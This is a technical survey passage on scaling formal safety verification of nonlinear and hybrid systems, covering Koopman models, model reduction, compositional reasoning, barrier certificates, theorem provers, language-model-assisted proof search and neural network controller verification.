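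Extended dynamic mode decomposition is a common way to approximate the Koopman operator. The user chooses a finite list of observables, called a dictionary, and evaluates them along recorded or simulated trajectories. Least squares then finds the matrix that best predicts the values at each time step from those at the previous step.

Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems after Koopman Operator Linearization*, used such models for reachability. They treated four known systems as black boxes and fitted each model to simulations only. The dictionaries contained polynomials in the state variables, sin t and cos t. Since the starting set is curved in the space of observables, the method first encloses it in a box. If the box is too coarse to prove safety, it splits the box or passes the exact nonlinear constraints to a solver called dReal. They ran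 each system with several unsafe sets at different distances, hence the ranges of times below:

| System | State variables | Observables | Largest relative error found | Seconds, Koopman | Seconds, Flow\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rössler | 3 | 70 | 5.8% | 3.5–9.5 | 55–78 |
| Steam governor | 3 | 71 | 0.24% | 19–183 | 61–285 |
| Coupled van der Pol | 4 | 131 | 0.94% | 0.6–54 | 251–1,665 |
| Biological model | 7 | 104 | 0.04% | 0.6–179 | 239–261 |

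The Koopman method was up to 440 times as fast as Flow\*, although it took three times as long on one version of the steam governor. It was fastest on the biological model when the unsafe set was far away, because the box was enough to prove safety without calling dReal.

However, Flow\* encloses all solutions of the actual differential equations at all times up to the horizon, whereas the Koopman method checks a fitted model at separate instants. Bak and colleagues measured the errors in the table by simulating from the corners and centres of the starting sets, so the error elsewhere could be larger. They do not add these errors to the computed sets, and they do not expect guaranteed bounds to be possible for systems known only through data.

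In general, a good fit to data does not give a sound error bound. The data cover finitely many states, so two systems could match at all of those states, and yield the same fitted model, but behave differently in between. Ruling this out requires an assumption that the data cannot supply, such as a limit on how quickly the system's rates of change vary from one state to another.

### Error bounds for fitted models

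Recent work adds error bounds to fitted Koopman models, each with its own assumptions. *An overview of Koopman-based control* (2025) separates two sources of error. The first is limited data, and under suitable assumptions the resulting error can be bounded with a stated probability. The second is the finite dictionary, which causes a projection error that more data does not remove. This error vanishes if the dictionary is closed under the dynamics, as x₁, x₂ and x₁² are in the exact example. Otherwise, a guarantee about the nonlinear system needs a separate bound on the projection error.

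*Data-driven Reachability Verification with Probabilistic Guarantees under Koopman Spectral Uncertainty* (2025) builds its sets from eigenfunctions of the Koopman operator, which are observables that only grow, decay or oscillate at a fixed rate. It assumes that the error in each approximate eigenfunction stays below a known constant. This assumption is strong because, according to the paper, even an accurate approximation of the operator can have spurious eigenvalues.

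*Trustworthy Koopman Operator Learning* (2026) computes error bounds from the same system snapshots used for the fit. In its high-dimensional and chaotic examples, the bounds followed the observed prediction errors. It also estimates the expected error for cases where the rigorous bounds are too loose to be useful, but an expected error cannot support a safety proof.

Another option is to measure the model's error on new trajectories and enlarge the reachable sets accordingly. *Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators* (2026) compares the fitted model with the true system on a set of calibration trajectories. It records each trajectory's largest weighted error over all time steps and state variables, uses these errors to derive a bound for each variable and time step, and enlarges the sets by those bounds. A new trajectory from the same distribution as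 the calibration trajectories then stays inside the enlarged sets with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses δ. With δ = 0.05, one trajectory in 20 may leave the sets, whereas a sound method would have to contain them all.

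## Can a large system be reduced or split?

Lifting a nonlinear system into a linear one adds variables, whereas model order reduction replaces a system with one that has fewer variables and behaves almost the same. Compositional verification keeps all the variables but divides them among several smaller problems. Both reduction and compositional verification can let a tool handle a system that would otherwise be too large, but the tool must again bound the effect of whatever it leaves out.

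### Balanced truncation

A safety property often concerns only a few outputs, such as the temperature at one point. In a linear system x′ = Ax + Bu with outputs y = Cx, many directions in the state space hardly affect those outputs. Balanced truncation finds these directions with two matrices called gramians, which solve the equations

AW_c + W_cAᵀ + BBᵀ = 0
AᵀW_o + W_oA + CᵀC = 0

The controllability gramian W_c describes how strongly the inputs can excite each state direction, and the observability gramian W_o describes how strongly each direction affects the outputs. The square roots of the eigenvalues of W_cW_o are the Hankel singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σₙ. The method changes coordinates so that both gramians equal the diagonal matrix of these values, then keeps only the first k coordinates.

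For a single variable with x′ = −x + bu and output cx, the Hankel singular value σ is |bc|/2. If b = 100 and c = 0.0001, the input drives the variable strongly, but the variable barely affects the output, and σ is only 0.005. With inputs between −1 and 1, deleting the variable changes the output by at most |bc| = 0.01.

### From a smaller model to a proof

Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2016), in *Order-Reduction Abstractions for Safety Verification of High-Dimensional Linear Systems*, use balanced truncation for safety proofs. By superposition, the output is the response to the inputs plus the response to the initial state, so they bound the error in each response and add the two bounds. If no input exceeds ‖u‖, the first error is at most

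2‖u‖ · [(2k + 1)σₖ₊₁ + (2k + 3)σₖ₊₂ + … + (2n − 1)σₙ]

The weights make this bound loose in high dimensions. If the variable above were the last of 1,000 unconnected variables, the bound for deleting it would be about 20, even though the true error is at most 0.01.

The second error arises because W_c accounts only for the inputs. The initial state may still be uncertain in a direction that no input can excite, and deleting that direction then changes the output. Tran and colleagues bound this error using the fact that, in balanced coordinates and without inputs, the length of the state vector cannot grow. The bound is quick to compute, but it limits the size of each model's output instead of the difference between them, so it doesn't shrink when the reduced model keeps more variables. For a model with 1,006 variables, the bound is 1.3 whether the reduced model has 10, 15 or 20. The theorem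 as stated omits a square root that its proof contains, which can make the bound too small, and it is unclear which version produced the published figures. A tighter bound requires an optimisation that ran out of time on the two largest models.

To prove safety, the method shrinks the safe region by the total error bound and uses SpaceEx to check that the reduced model stays inside. If the result is inconclusive, it adds a variable and tries again. The table shows the smallest reduced model for each linear system, with a limit of two hours per run:

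| System | State variables | After reduction | Largest error bound | Seconds, reduced | Seconds, full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor control | 8 | 4 | 0.047 | 17.6 | 27 |
| Helicopter | 28 | 10 | 0.053 | 81 | 287 |
| Building | 48 | 6 | 0.012 | 43.5 | 893 |
| Partial differential equation | 84 | 6 | 0.033 | 402 | Over 7,200 |
| Space station part | 270 | 10 | 0.00044 | 84.8 | Over 7,200 |
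| FOM model | 1,006 | 10 | 3.5 | 82.8 | Over 7,200 |

How much these errors matter depends on the safety limits. The largest model's output must stay below 45, so an error of 3.5 leaves plenty of room. The building's output must stay below 0.008, but the error bound is 0.012, so the reduced model could prove the building safe only if its own output stayed below −0.004. The short run time is not evidence that it did.

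For the space station, one output must stay between −0.0005 and 0.0005. Its error bound is 0.0003, so the reduced model's output must stay within ±0.0002. The formula above gives an input error of 1.7, thousands of times the limit, so Tran and colleagues estimated this error by simulation. They note that a simulated bound can be too small and suggest enlarging it by an assumed percentage. The proof is sound only if that percentage is large enough. In the table, only the bound for the largest model involves no simulation.

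Linear systems need reduction less than they did in 2016, because CORA has verified a heated-block model with 125,000 variables directly. At that size, each gramian would take 125 GB to store as a full matrix.

### What is missing for nonlinear systems

Tran and colleagues leave unstable and nonlinear systems to future work. The gramians describe a system with fixed matrices A, B and C, but in a nonlinear system the importance of a direction depends on the state. Suppose that the output is x and

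x′ = −x + xz
z′ = −z + u

Linearizing at x = z = 0 removes the term xz, so z no longer affects x and balanced truncation deletes z. In the reduced model, x always decays. But if the input holds z at 2 in the full system, the first equation becomes x′ = x and the output grows exponentially.

Superposition doesn't hold either, so one can't bound the errors from the inputs and the initial state separately and add them. A small error can also have a large effect if the system has several steady states. In *Formal and Compositional Analysis of Power Systems using Reachable Sets*, Althoff simulates a 0.323-second loss of a power plant in the IEEE 14-bus network. From some starting states the network returns to its original steady state, and from others it settles into a different one. Near the boundary between the two groups, even a very accurate reduced model could end up in the wrong steady state.

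Guards cause a similar problem, because a small error can change which switch happens next. Tran and colleagues handle switched systems that don't have this problem, because the switches happen at fixed times and reset the state into a known set. For guards that depend on the state, they suggest treating the guard's variables as outputs, so that the error bound covers them too.

### Verifying the parts separately

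A system can be split without deleting anything. In assume-guarantee reasoning, we verify each part under an assumption about its neighbours, usually that the variables it receives from them stay within certain ranges. Each part must in turn guarantee the ranges that its neighbours assume. An assumption paired with a guarantee is called a contract.

Suppose that x stays in its range if y stays in its own, and vice versa. Induction over time can show that both stay in range, even though each guarantee depends on the other. Both variables start inside their ranges. If one ever left, there would be a first moment when it did, and until then each part would have received only inputs that its proof covers. If those proofs keep both variables strictly inside their ranges, neither can leave at that moment, because trajectories are continuous.

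A small-gain condition gives bounds that hold for all time. Let R be the largest value that |x| has reached so far and S the largest value of |y|. Suppose that separate analyses show that

R ≤ p + g₁S and S ≤ q + g₂R

where the gains g₁ and g₂ measure how strongly each part responds to the other. Inserting the second inequality into the first gives

R ≤ (p + g₁q)/(1 − g₁g₂), provided that g₁g₂ < 1

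If the product of the gains is less than 1, a disturbance is weaker after travelling once around the loop. If the product is 1 or more, these two inequalities give no bound, although the system may still be stable.

### A stable system that boxes cannot prove stable

Consider the system

x′ = −x + ay
y′ = −y − ax

A trajectory's squared distance from the origin satisfies (x² + y²)′ = −2(x² + y²), because a appears only in two terms that cancel. Every trajectory therefore approaches the origin for any value of a.

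Now suppose we analyse x and y separately and assume only that each stays between −1 and 1. When x reaches 1, its rate of change is −1 + ay, which can be as high as −1 + |a|. x is guaranteed to stay in its range only if this is not positive, which requires |a| ≤ 1. Unequal ranges |x| ≤ r and |y| ≤ s give the same limit, because the two checks require |a|s ≤ r and |a|r ≤ s, which together imply |a| ≤ 1.

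For a = 2, the separate bounds grow as e^t. After 5 units of time they allow x to be as large as 148, while the true value is below 0.01. When y pushes x up, x pushes y down, so y cannot keep pushing for long. The separate bounds ignore this relation, so the analysis must allow y to stay at its maximum the whole time.

A different contract works for every a. The two equations give

(x²)′ = −2x² + 2axy
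(y²)′ = −2y² − 2axy

If x² gains 2axy through the coupling, y² loses the same amount. Each part's equation can be proved separately, and adding the two equations cancels the exchange. A program can find suitable ranges by trying some and enlarging them, but someone has to think of looking for an exchange like this one. Differential dynamic logic can express either kind of contract as an implication, so a proof about one part holds for any neighbour that meets the assumption.

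### Decomposed flowpipes

Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2016), in *Decomposed Reachability Analysis for Nonlinear Systems*, apply assume-guarantee reasoning to Taylor models. They draw a graph with one node per variable and a link wherever one variable appears in another's equation. An integer program then divides the nodes into groups of limited size and cuts as few links as possible. In each equation, an interval replaces every variable that lies across a cut. For each time step, the method does the following:

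1. Enlarge the current range of each cut variable to get an assumed interval.
2. Compute a separate flowpipe for each group, letting the cut variables vary arbitrarily within their intervals.
3. Check that the cut variables stay inside the assumed intervals. If they don't, enlarge the intervals and return to step 2.
4. Replace the assumed intervals with the ranges just computed and tighten the flowpipes, repeating while this brings a clear improvement.

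Splitting the system makes the polynomials much smaller. At degree 4, a polynomial in 12 variables can have 1,820 monomials, but one in four variables can have only 70. But each cut variable now acts as a disturbance that can vary over time, which enlarges the remainders. Tracking the remainders symbolically helps. On an enzyme model with two variables and slightly varying parameters, Flow\* failed at time 4.44, while the symbolic version reached the full horizon of 10 in 18 seconds of computation.

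The method was fast enough for online monitoring of three cars with 12 state variables, four per car. The model is nonlinear, unlike the platoon benchmark in ARCH-COMP. The method predicted all positions over the next 0.99 seconds in 0.68 to 0.81 seconds, about a tenth of the time that Flow\* needed. The coupling is unusually simple because the middle car reacts to the positions of the other two, which don't react to it, so there is no circularity to resolve.

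The Laub-Loomis model is a better test because its parts influence each other in both directions. Chen and Sankaranarayanan split its seven variables into groups of three and four, with three of the variables affecting the group they are not in. For an initial set of ±0.1 and a time horizon of 10, their method computed sets only slightly larger than those from Flow\*, in much less time. Their benchmarks have 7 to 30 variables.

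They also bound how far the decomposed system can drift from the original. Let E be the largest change in the rates that the intervals can cause, and L the Lipschitz constant, which limits how quickly the rates vary between states. After time t, the difference is at most

(E/L)(e^(Lt) − 1)

With E = 0.001 and L = 1, this bound is 0.0017 after 1 unit of time and 22 after 10. The actual difference may be far smaller, but the formula guarantees little over long horizons.

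One of their examples is hard to reconcile with the method as described. In x′ = x + 2y + 0.1y², only y keeps x from growing. When the method replaces y with an interval, two values of x that start 0.2 apart can receive the same values of y, and they are then about 11 apart after 4 units of time. The published range for x at that time is 0.14 wide. Either the tool kept more of the relation between x and y than the description suggests, or the range is too narrow for the decomposed system.

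### Splitting a power grid

Althoff tried two ways of splitting the 14-bus network, which has 15 state variables. The first divided it into two subsystems and computed a reachable set for each, assuming ranges for the voltages and phase angles at the lines between them. The sets grew uncontrollably after 0.27 seconds. As with the boxes above, the voltages and angles could take any values within their ranges, including combinations that excite oscillations that cannot occur in the connected network.

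The second approach splits only part of the calculation. The tool uses conservative linearization, and bounding the linearization error takes about 90% of the computing time. That step needs on the order of n⁵ operations, where n is the number of state and algebraic variables, while the other steps need n³. Althoff therefore bounded the error separately for each subsystem but computed one reachable set for the whole network, which preserved the relations between its variables. The results were almost indistinguishable from those without a split.

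Dividing n variables into four equal groups reduces n⁵ to 4(n/4)⁵, a factor of 256, not counting the extra inputs at the cuts. The 30-bus network, split into four subsystems, took less time than the unsplit 14-bus network. The 30-bus network has 18 state variables, so simulating every corner of the initial set would take 2¹⁸ runs of about 1.5 seconds each, or about four and a half days. Althoff's analysis was about 100 times faster and also covers all the states between the corners.

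CORA used the same kind of split for the 14-bus benchmark in 2026. *Compositional transient stability analysis of power systems* (El-Guindy, Chen and Althoff, 2017) presents another compositional algorithm, which gains most of its efficiency from reformulating the transmission network. The block method for linear systems splits only the sets and keeps its matrices at full size.

### Where to cut

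Hamilton-Jacobi methods can split a system into smaller problems and still reconstruct the exact reachable set if the system consists of self-contained subsystems, whose equations involve only their own variables. *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2016) takes this approach. The subsystems may share variables. For example, a vehicle's two position coordinates both depend on its heading but not on each other, so each coordinate forms a self-contained subsystem with the heading. Bogomolov and colleagues point out that requiring this structure is a strong assumption.

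A tool can also split the formulas instead of the system. A term such as x sin y becomes w = sin y followed by the product xw, so the tool only has to enclose functions of one or two variables. In *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition* (2023), Siefert, Bird and colleagues combine this idea with hybrid zonotopes. They report that computation scales linearly with the state dimension and memory grows linearly with time, although finding a variable's maximum in the resulting set can still be slow.

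Other methods describe each component with logical formulas. In *Compositional Relational Abstraction for Nonlinear Hybrid Systems*, Chen, Mover and Sankaranarayanan (2017) turn flowpipes for small components into relations in linear arithmetic, then combine the relations into a model that software-verification tools can check. In *Modular SMT-Based Analysis of Nonlinear Hybrid Systems*, Bae and Gao encode a network of hybrid components as formulas over the real numbers and pass them to a solver.

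When contracts give only ranges for the shared variables, a split works best if few variables cross the cut and each part responds weakly to the others. Engineered systems often have suitable places to cut, for instance between cars that exchange only their positions. If every variable affects every other, all n variables cross any cut, and the contracts amount to a box around the whole state.

A strongly coupled system can still be split if a contract captures how the parts interact, as the exchange contract for x and y does. The methods of Althoff and of Chen and Sankaranarayanan find their ranges automatically, one short time step at a time. For a bound that holds for all time, either the ranges must also satisfy a condition such as small gain, or someone must find a better contract.

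## Does deductive proof scale better than reachability?

A deductive proof shows that a property, once true, stays true, without computing where trajectories go. Its length need not depend on the time horizon, and sometimes hardly depends on the state dimension. Problems that take flowpipe tools hours can then become trivial. However, someone has to find the right invariant, and the remaining arithmetic can be harder than any step of a flowpipe computation.

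### Differential invariants

Let e be an expression in the state variables of x′ = f(x). By the chain rule, its rate of change along any trajectory is

e′ = (∂e/∂x₁)f₁(x) + … + (∂e/∂xₙ)fₙ(x)

This formula needs only the differential equations, not their solutions. If e ≥ 0 at the start and e′ ≥ 0 at every state, e never becomes negative. If e′ = 0 at every state, e keeps its starting value. Properties proved this way are called differential invariants.

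The constant sum in the stiff Robertson reaction is a very simple one. Adding the three equations gives

(x + y + z)′ = (−αx + βyz) + (αx − βyz − γy²) + γy² = 0

Geretti and colleagues report that KeYmaera X proves this in 326 proof steps and 0.2 seconds, using a two-command script. The proof holds for every starting state, for unlimited time, and for all values of α, β and γ, including negative ones. The symbolic proof takes no time steps, so it isn't affected by the stiffness that made DynIbex take almost two hours.

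But a fixed sum still allows x to be 1,000 and y to be −999. A further invariant is that concentrations that start at zero or above stay there, so each lies between 0 and 1. In the stiffest setting, y also stays below 0.0003, because its rate of change at that value is at most 0.4 − 10⁷ × 0.0003² = −0.5. These invariants don't give a narrow range for x at time 40, whereas a flowpipe does.

Some invariants work in any dimension. The earlier two-variable example with cancelling coupling terms extends to n variables:

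xᵢ′ = −xᵢ + kᵢ₁x₁ + … + kᵢₙxₙ, where kᵢⱼ = −kⱼᵢ

The sum of the squares again shrinks at a rate of twice its value, and the same proof works for two variables or a million.

KeYmaera X proved in 1.7 seconds that xy³e^(−x−3y) remains constant in the Lotka-Volterra population model. Each trajectory therefore stays on one curve for all time, for any positive starting populations. Most systems have no such conserved quantity, so their safety proofs must use an inequality instead.

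### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate is a function B that satisfies three conditions:

- B ≤ 0 at every starting state.
- B > 0 at every unsafe state.
- B′ < 0 wherever B = 0.

To reach an unsafe state, a trajectory would have to carry B up through zero, which the last condition forbids. Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2025), in *BarrierBench*, give a four-variable example:

x₁′ = −x₁ + 4.5
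x₂′ = x₁ − x₂ − 3
x₃′ = −0.5x₃
x₄′ = −0.3x₄

At the start, x₁ is between 1.75 and 2.25 and the other variables are near zero. The unsafe states have both x₁ and x₂ between 9 and 10. Writing u for x₁ − 4.5 and v for x₂ − 1.5, the certificate is

B = u² + v² + x₃² + x₄² − 25

B is below −14 at the start and above 51 at every unsafe state. Its rate of change is

B′ = −[u² + v² + (u − v)² + x₃² + 0.6x₄²]

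The bracket is a sum of squares that is zero only at the equilibrium, where B is −25. So B′ is negative wherever B = 0, and the system is safe forever.

The inequality in the last condition must be strict. Suppose x′ = 1 and x starts at 0, and let B = x². Then B′ = 2x, which is zero at the only point where B = 0. If B′ ≤ 0 were enough, this would "prove" that x stays at 0, although x grows steadily.

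### Searching for sums of squares

A program can look for a barrier certificate by giving B unknown coefficients and requiring certain polynomials to be sums of squares. A polynomial p is a sum of squares if and only if

p = mᵀWm

where m is a vector of monomials of up to half the degree of p, and W is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Finding such a W is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem with efficient solvers. To prove p ≥ 0 only where g ≥ 0, the program looks for a sum of squares σ such that p − σg is also a sum of squares.

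The size of W depends on the dimension and the degree:

| State variables | Rows of W, degree 4 | Rows of W, degree 6 | Coefficients to match, degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| 7 | 36 | 120 | 330 |
| 15 | 136 | 816 | 3,876 |
| 100 | 5,151 | 176,851 | 4.6 million |

A standard interior-point solver stores a matrix with one row and one column for each coefficient to match. With 100 variables and degree 4, that matrix would take about 170 TB, unless the solver can exploit sparsity. Nonlinear dynamics also raise the degree. The Laub-Loomis model contains products of two variables, so a B of degree 4 has a B′ of degree 5. A sum of squares must have even degree, so the condition on B′ needs one of degree 6, and the matrix that represents it has 120 rows instead of 36.

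The condition on B′ causes another difficulty because it applies only where B = 0. A common remedy is to require B′ − λB < 0 everywhere in the domain, where λ is another polynomial. If the program searches for B and λ together, their unknown coefficients multiply each other and the problem is no longer convex. Ren and Zhao (2026) note in *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* that such bilinear problems are NP-hard. Fixing λ makes the search for B convex but can rule out every valid B. Checking a known B is also a convex problem.

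### PRoTECT in the competition

PRoTECT searches for polynomial barriers of several degrees in parallel. In 2026 it proved the Laub-Loomis model safe in 4.4 seconds for each of the three initial sets. JuliaReach took about one second but covered only 20 units of time, whereas PRoTECT's proof covers all time. Widening the initial set did not increase PRoTECT's run time, because W stays the same size.

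The coupled van der Pol oscillators took 338 seconds. PRoTECT's developer had to extend the tool to handle the uncertain coupling and a barrier B(x, t) that changes over the time horizon of 7. The solver was numerically unstable, and the certificate satisfies its conditions only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁷. This is not yet a proof by the definition of soundness used here, but it would become one if an exact calculation showed that the certificate, or a slightly adjusted version, meets all the conditions.

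PRoTECT solved none of the other five nonlinear benchmarks. It accepts only polynomial dynamics, so it cannot handle the traffic model's trigonometric terms. It doesn't support guards or mode switches, so it cannot model the spacecraft or count crossings in the Lotka-Volterra benchmark. It can represent the Robertson reaction, but that benchmark limits the width of the final set, which a barrier cannot express.

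Lifting can remove trigonometric terms. If an angle θ changes at rate ω, the new variables s = sin θ and c = cos θ satisfy s′ = cω and c′ = −sω, which are polynomial. *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (2026) applies lifting to two robot models. With 1,000 samples for the synthesis, six or seven barriers together certified more than 99% of the states tested, and the solver took less than half a minute for each model. A baseline that represented the dynamics differently needed 15 and 26 barriers and took nearly two minutes.

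### The cost of real arithmetic

KeYmaera X uses proof rules to reduce a claim about a hybrid system to claims about real numbers. It passes these to Z3 or Wolfram Engine and accepts the answers without checking them. Both tools can use quantifier elimination, which turns a formula containing "for all" or "there exists" into an equivalent one without them. For example, "there exists an x with x² + bx + c = 0" becomes b² − 4c ≥ 0.

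This is always possible for polynomials, but in the worst case the work grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. The usual method, cylindrical algebraic decomposition, removes one variable at a time. Each removal combines the polynomials in pairs and can roughly square their number. Ten polynomials can become 100 after one removal, 10,000 after two and 10⁶⁴ after six. Their degrees grow similarly.

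Most practical formulas need far less work than this. Singly exponential algorithms also exist for formulas that contain only "for all", like the barrier conditions, although practical tools rarely use them. Dimension is still an obstacle. KeYmaera X was not tried on the 15-variable power system in 2026, because the arithmetic is hard for its solvers and people would probably have to do parts of it by hand.

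The Lotka-Volterra benchmark shows that even a problem with two variables can be too hard for the solvers. To count the crossings, KeYmaera X must determine where the curve xy³e^(−x−3y) = K meets the guard circle, with K set by the starting populations. Its developers wrote a formula for whether the curve crosses the circle, but the solvers cannot yet decide it. The formula contains an exponential, which puts it outside the polynomial fragment, so quantifier elimination is not guaranteed to succeed even with unlimited time.

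Without a suitable invariant, KeYmaera X can certify a Taylor model instead. For the van der Pol oscillators, this took 54 million proof steps and 6 seconds for 0.1 units of time, with the coupling fixed at 1. The proved formula also rules out only states in which both velocities reach the limit at once. Laub-Loomis took 23 million steps and about 13 seconds for 0.1 units. At these rates, the full horizons would take 7 and 42 minutes, but later intervals could take longer if the sets widen. JuliaReach covers both horizons in about a second or less. KeYmaera X's developers call this feature an early preview. It scales no better than reachability because it does the same flowpipe computation and also proves each step formally.

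### Finding a proof and checking it

The competition's theorem-proving category measures how much help a prover needs. Mitsch, Jin and colleagues (2026), in the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* on theorem proving, ran KeYmaera X with complete proof scripts, with hints such as invariants, and with no help:

| Problems | Total | Proved with scripts | With hints | Automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear, no switching | 141 | 101 | 56 | 85 |
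| Hybrid case studies | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 |

The hints appear to do harm only because the prover no longer falls back on full automation when a proof with hints fails. In 2025 it proved 96 of the 141 nonlinear problems with hints and 59 automatically.

Checking a finished proof is usually quick. The 101 successful scripts took 1.1 seconds on average and 14 seconds at most. The case studies of trains, aircraft and robots took up to 31 seconds. Finding the proof is often the bottleneck. Another prover, HHLPy, verified 103 of the 141 problems after users supplied invariants and proof rules. Its developers had not found a suitable invariant for most of the others.

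Deductive proof also depends on software maintenance. According to the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, KeYmaera X took 27 seconds to prove that the traffic benchmark's control inputs stay within their limits for every possible tracking controller, but it did not prove that the car avoids collisions. In 2026 the input proof no longer counted, because a bug introduced while porting the prover made its final check fail.

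### Can AI systems find the proofs?

A language model can suggest an invariant or proof script for other software to check. If the checker is sound, a wrong suggestion wastes time but cannot produce a false proof.

In *BarrierBench*, Taheri and colleagues tested two language models on 100 systems with one to eight variables. From a single prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 found valid barriers for 41 systems and ChatGPT-4o for 17. Adding a search for similar solved problems and feedback from solvers raised the totals to 90 and 46. Both models are now old, so current ones would probably do better.

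The benchmark also contains easy problems. For 68 systems, the model designs the controller as well as the barrier. In one four-variable example, every variable has its own control input, so the model could push each variable towards zero and use a sphere as the barrier. Real systems rarely have a control input for every variable. The checker also sometimes replaces functions with Taylor approximations, which is sound only if it bounds the approximation error.

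Ren and Zhao give results by dimension. They trained a small language model, with 0.6 billion parameters, on 100,000 generated systems and used convex sum-of-squares checks on its suggestions. They compared it with PENBMI, which searches for the barrier and multipliers together, and FOSSIL 2.0, which trains neural networks as barriers:

| State variables | Language model | PENBMI | FOSSIL 2.0 | Seconds, language model | Seconds, PENBMI |
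|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6% | 54.8% | 95.2% | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 61.6% | 38.8% | 73.9% | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 50.8% | 24.8% | 41.7% | 1.7 | 38 |
| 5 | 50.0% | 27.2% | 24.3% | 4.0 | 55 |

The language model did better than FOSSIL 2.0 only on systems with four or five variables. It also had an advantage, because Ren and Zhao generated the test systems the same way as the training systems. They chose a polynomial B first and then built dynamics along which B always decreases. Every test system therefore had a polynomial barrier like those in the training data, which is not guaranteed for systems from engineering.

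*SLyM* (Fu, Li and You, 2026) searches for Lyapunov functions, which are positive everywhere except at an equilibrium and never increase along trajectories. Finding one proves that the equilibrium is stable. A language model proposes the terms, such as x₁² or x₁e^(x₁), and a convex program chooses the coefficients. The method succeeded on 92 of 109 systems from the control literature, while the sum-of-squares tool SOSTOOLS succeeded on 68. On 600 generated systems with two to five variables, it succeeded on 326 and SOSTOOLS on 174. Part of this gap arises because 200 of the generated systems are non-polynomial, which SOSTOOLS cannot handle. The method used both formal and numerical checks to accept functions, so the totals may include some without a complete proof.

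In the most ambitious experiment, reported in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write whole proofs as KeYmaera X scripts, run them and summarise what went wrong before trying again. It proved all five case studies, none of which KeYmaera X could prove automatically, but only two without the summaries. Each case study took up to eight attempts and between 48 minutes and two hours, and cost $5.70 to $15.60 in model calls. A human expert had taken three days to prove one of them, a reactor cooling system.

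Their Lotka-Volterra case shows what such a proof can involve. A forest department may add predators and prey at unpredictable intervals and must keep both populations above a minimum forever. GPT-5's 49-line script adds just enough animals to reach the equilibrium, where both populations stop changing. The ordinary invariant rule fails here because the rates are zero only at the equilibrium. GPT-5 instead chose a rarer rule that checks the derivatives only where the invariant holds, but includes enough higher derivatives to be sound. (This rule would reject the false proof about x² above, because the second derivative of x² is 2.)

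The proof holds for unlimited time and all parameter values that meet its assumptions, but it avoids the hard part of the dynamics by keeping the system at a single point. It also requires both populations to start at or below the equilibrium.

These experiments are good evidence that AI can make proofs easier to find. They provide little evidence about high dimensions, since the generated systems had at most five variables and those in *BarrierBench* have at most eight. Suggesting a better candidate also doesn't reduce the computation needed to check it. Fu and colleagues note that solvers often time out when checking neural Lyapunov functions for systems with only four to six variables. A compact formula can be easier to check, so AI helps most when it finds a simple invariant that people have missed.

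### Whether a short proof exists

Some systems have no simple invariant. Fu and colleagues point out that even a polynomial system whose trajectories all converge to one equilibrium may have no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree. A sum-of-squares search for one will then fail regardless of computing power. For barriers on bounded regions, sum-of-squares proofs exist under fairly mild conditions if the inequalities hold strictly, but Ren and Zhao note that the required degree can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

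Even when an invariant exists, its description can be long. Tucker's invariant for the Lorenz system, which has only three variables, was a list of 7,260 rectangles.

If reachability is undecidable for a class of automata, there is no computable bound on the length of their safety proofs. With such a bound, a program could decide reachability by checking every proof up to that length and declaring the system unsafe if none worked. Some safe automata therefore have extremely long proofs or none at all, and no AI system can change that. Like undecidability itself, however, this result implies little about typical engineered systems.

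## What changes when the system contains a neural network?

A neural network can serve as the controller, the perception system, or the plant model in a control system. As a controller, it reads the state and sets the inputs of a plant whose equations are known. As a perception system, it turns camera images into information the controller can use. As a plant model, it replaces the differential equation. A network is an explicit formula, so a tool can enclose its outputs in all three cases. But there is no equation for the images that a given state can produce, and a proof about a learned plant model may not hold for the real plant.

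### Pushing a set through the layers

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a constant vector and applies an activation function, commonly ReLU(z) = max(0, z), to every entry. The first two steps map a zonotope exactly to another zonotope, as in a linear system, so only the activation needs an approximation.

Take a controller with one input x, two hidden neurons and the output

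u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x)

This is a roundabout way of writing u = −x, which makes the methods easy to check. Let x lie between −1 and 1.

Interval bounds are the simplest method. Both neurons receive values between −1 and 1 and output values between 0 and 1, so u lies between −1 and 1. That range is exact here, but in deeper networks it is usually too wide, because each weight matrix W multiplies the widths of the intervals by |W|, which is the wrapping effect again.

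Linear relaxation instead encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If z lies between −p and q, with p and q positive, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ q(z + p)/(p + q), for any α between 0 and 1

The method CROWN substitutes such lines backwards through the layers until linear functions of the network's input bound its output. With α = ½, the example gives

−x − ½ ≤ u ≤ −x + ½

Zonotope analysis adds one generator for every ReLU neuron whose input can have either sign. If the input ranges from −p to q, the analysis replaces the ReLU with a line of slope q/(p + q), and the new generator covers the error.

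Branching removes the error by treating z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 separately, since ReLU is linear in each case. In the example, both branches give exactly u = −x. With k undecided neurons, there can be 2ᵏ branches. The ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance have 300 neurons each, so there can be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ branches if all of them are undecided. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, but tools branch only where their bounds are too loose, and the best ones solve every standard ACAS Xu problem.

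### Why a loop is harder than a single pass

If the controller acts on a plant whose next state is x + u, the true next state is always 0. A tool that passes on only the range of u must treat x and u as independent, so it adds two intervals from −1 to 1 and gets a range of −2 to 2. The computed range doubles at every step and reaches ±1,024 after ten, even though the range of u is exact for the given set of states.

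The linear bounds do better because they keep the relation between u and x. Adding x to them gives a next state between −½ and ½, and after ten steps the range is about ±0.001. Taken alone, the same bounds only limit u to between −1.5 and 1.5, a wider range than the interval result. A method that gives a tighter output range for a network can therefore be the worse choice when the network is in a feedback loop.

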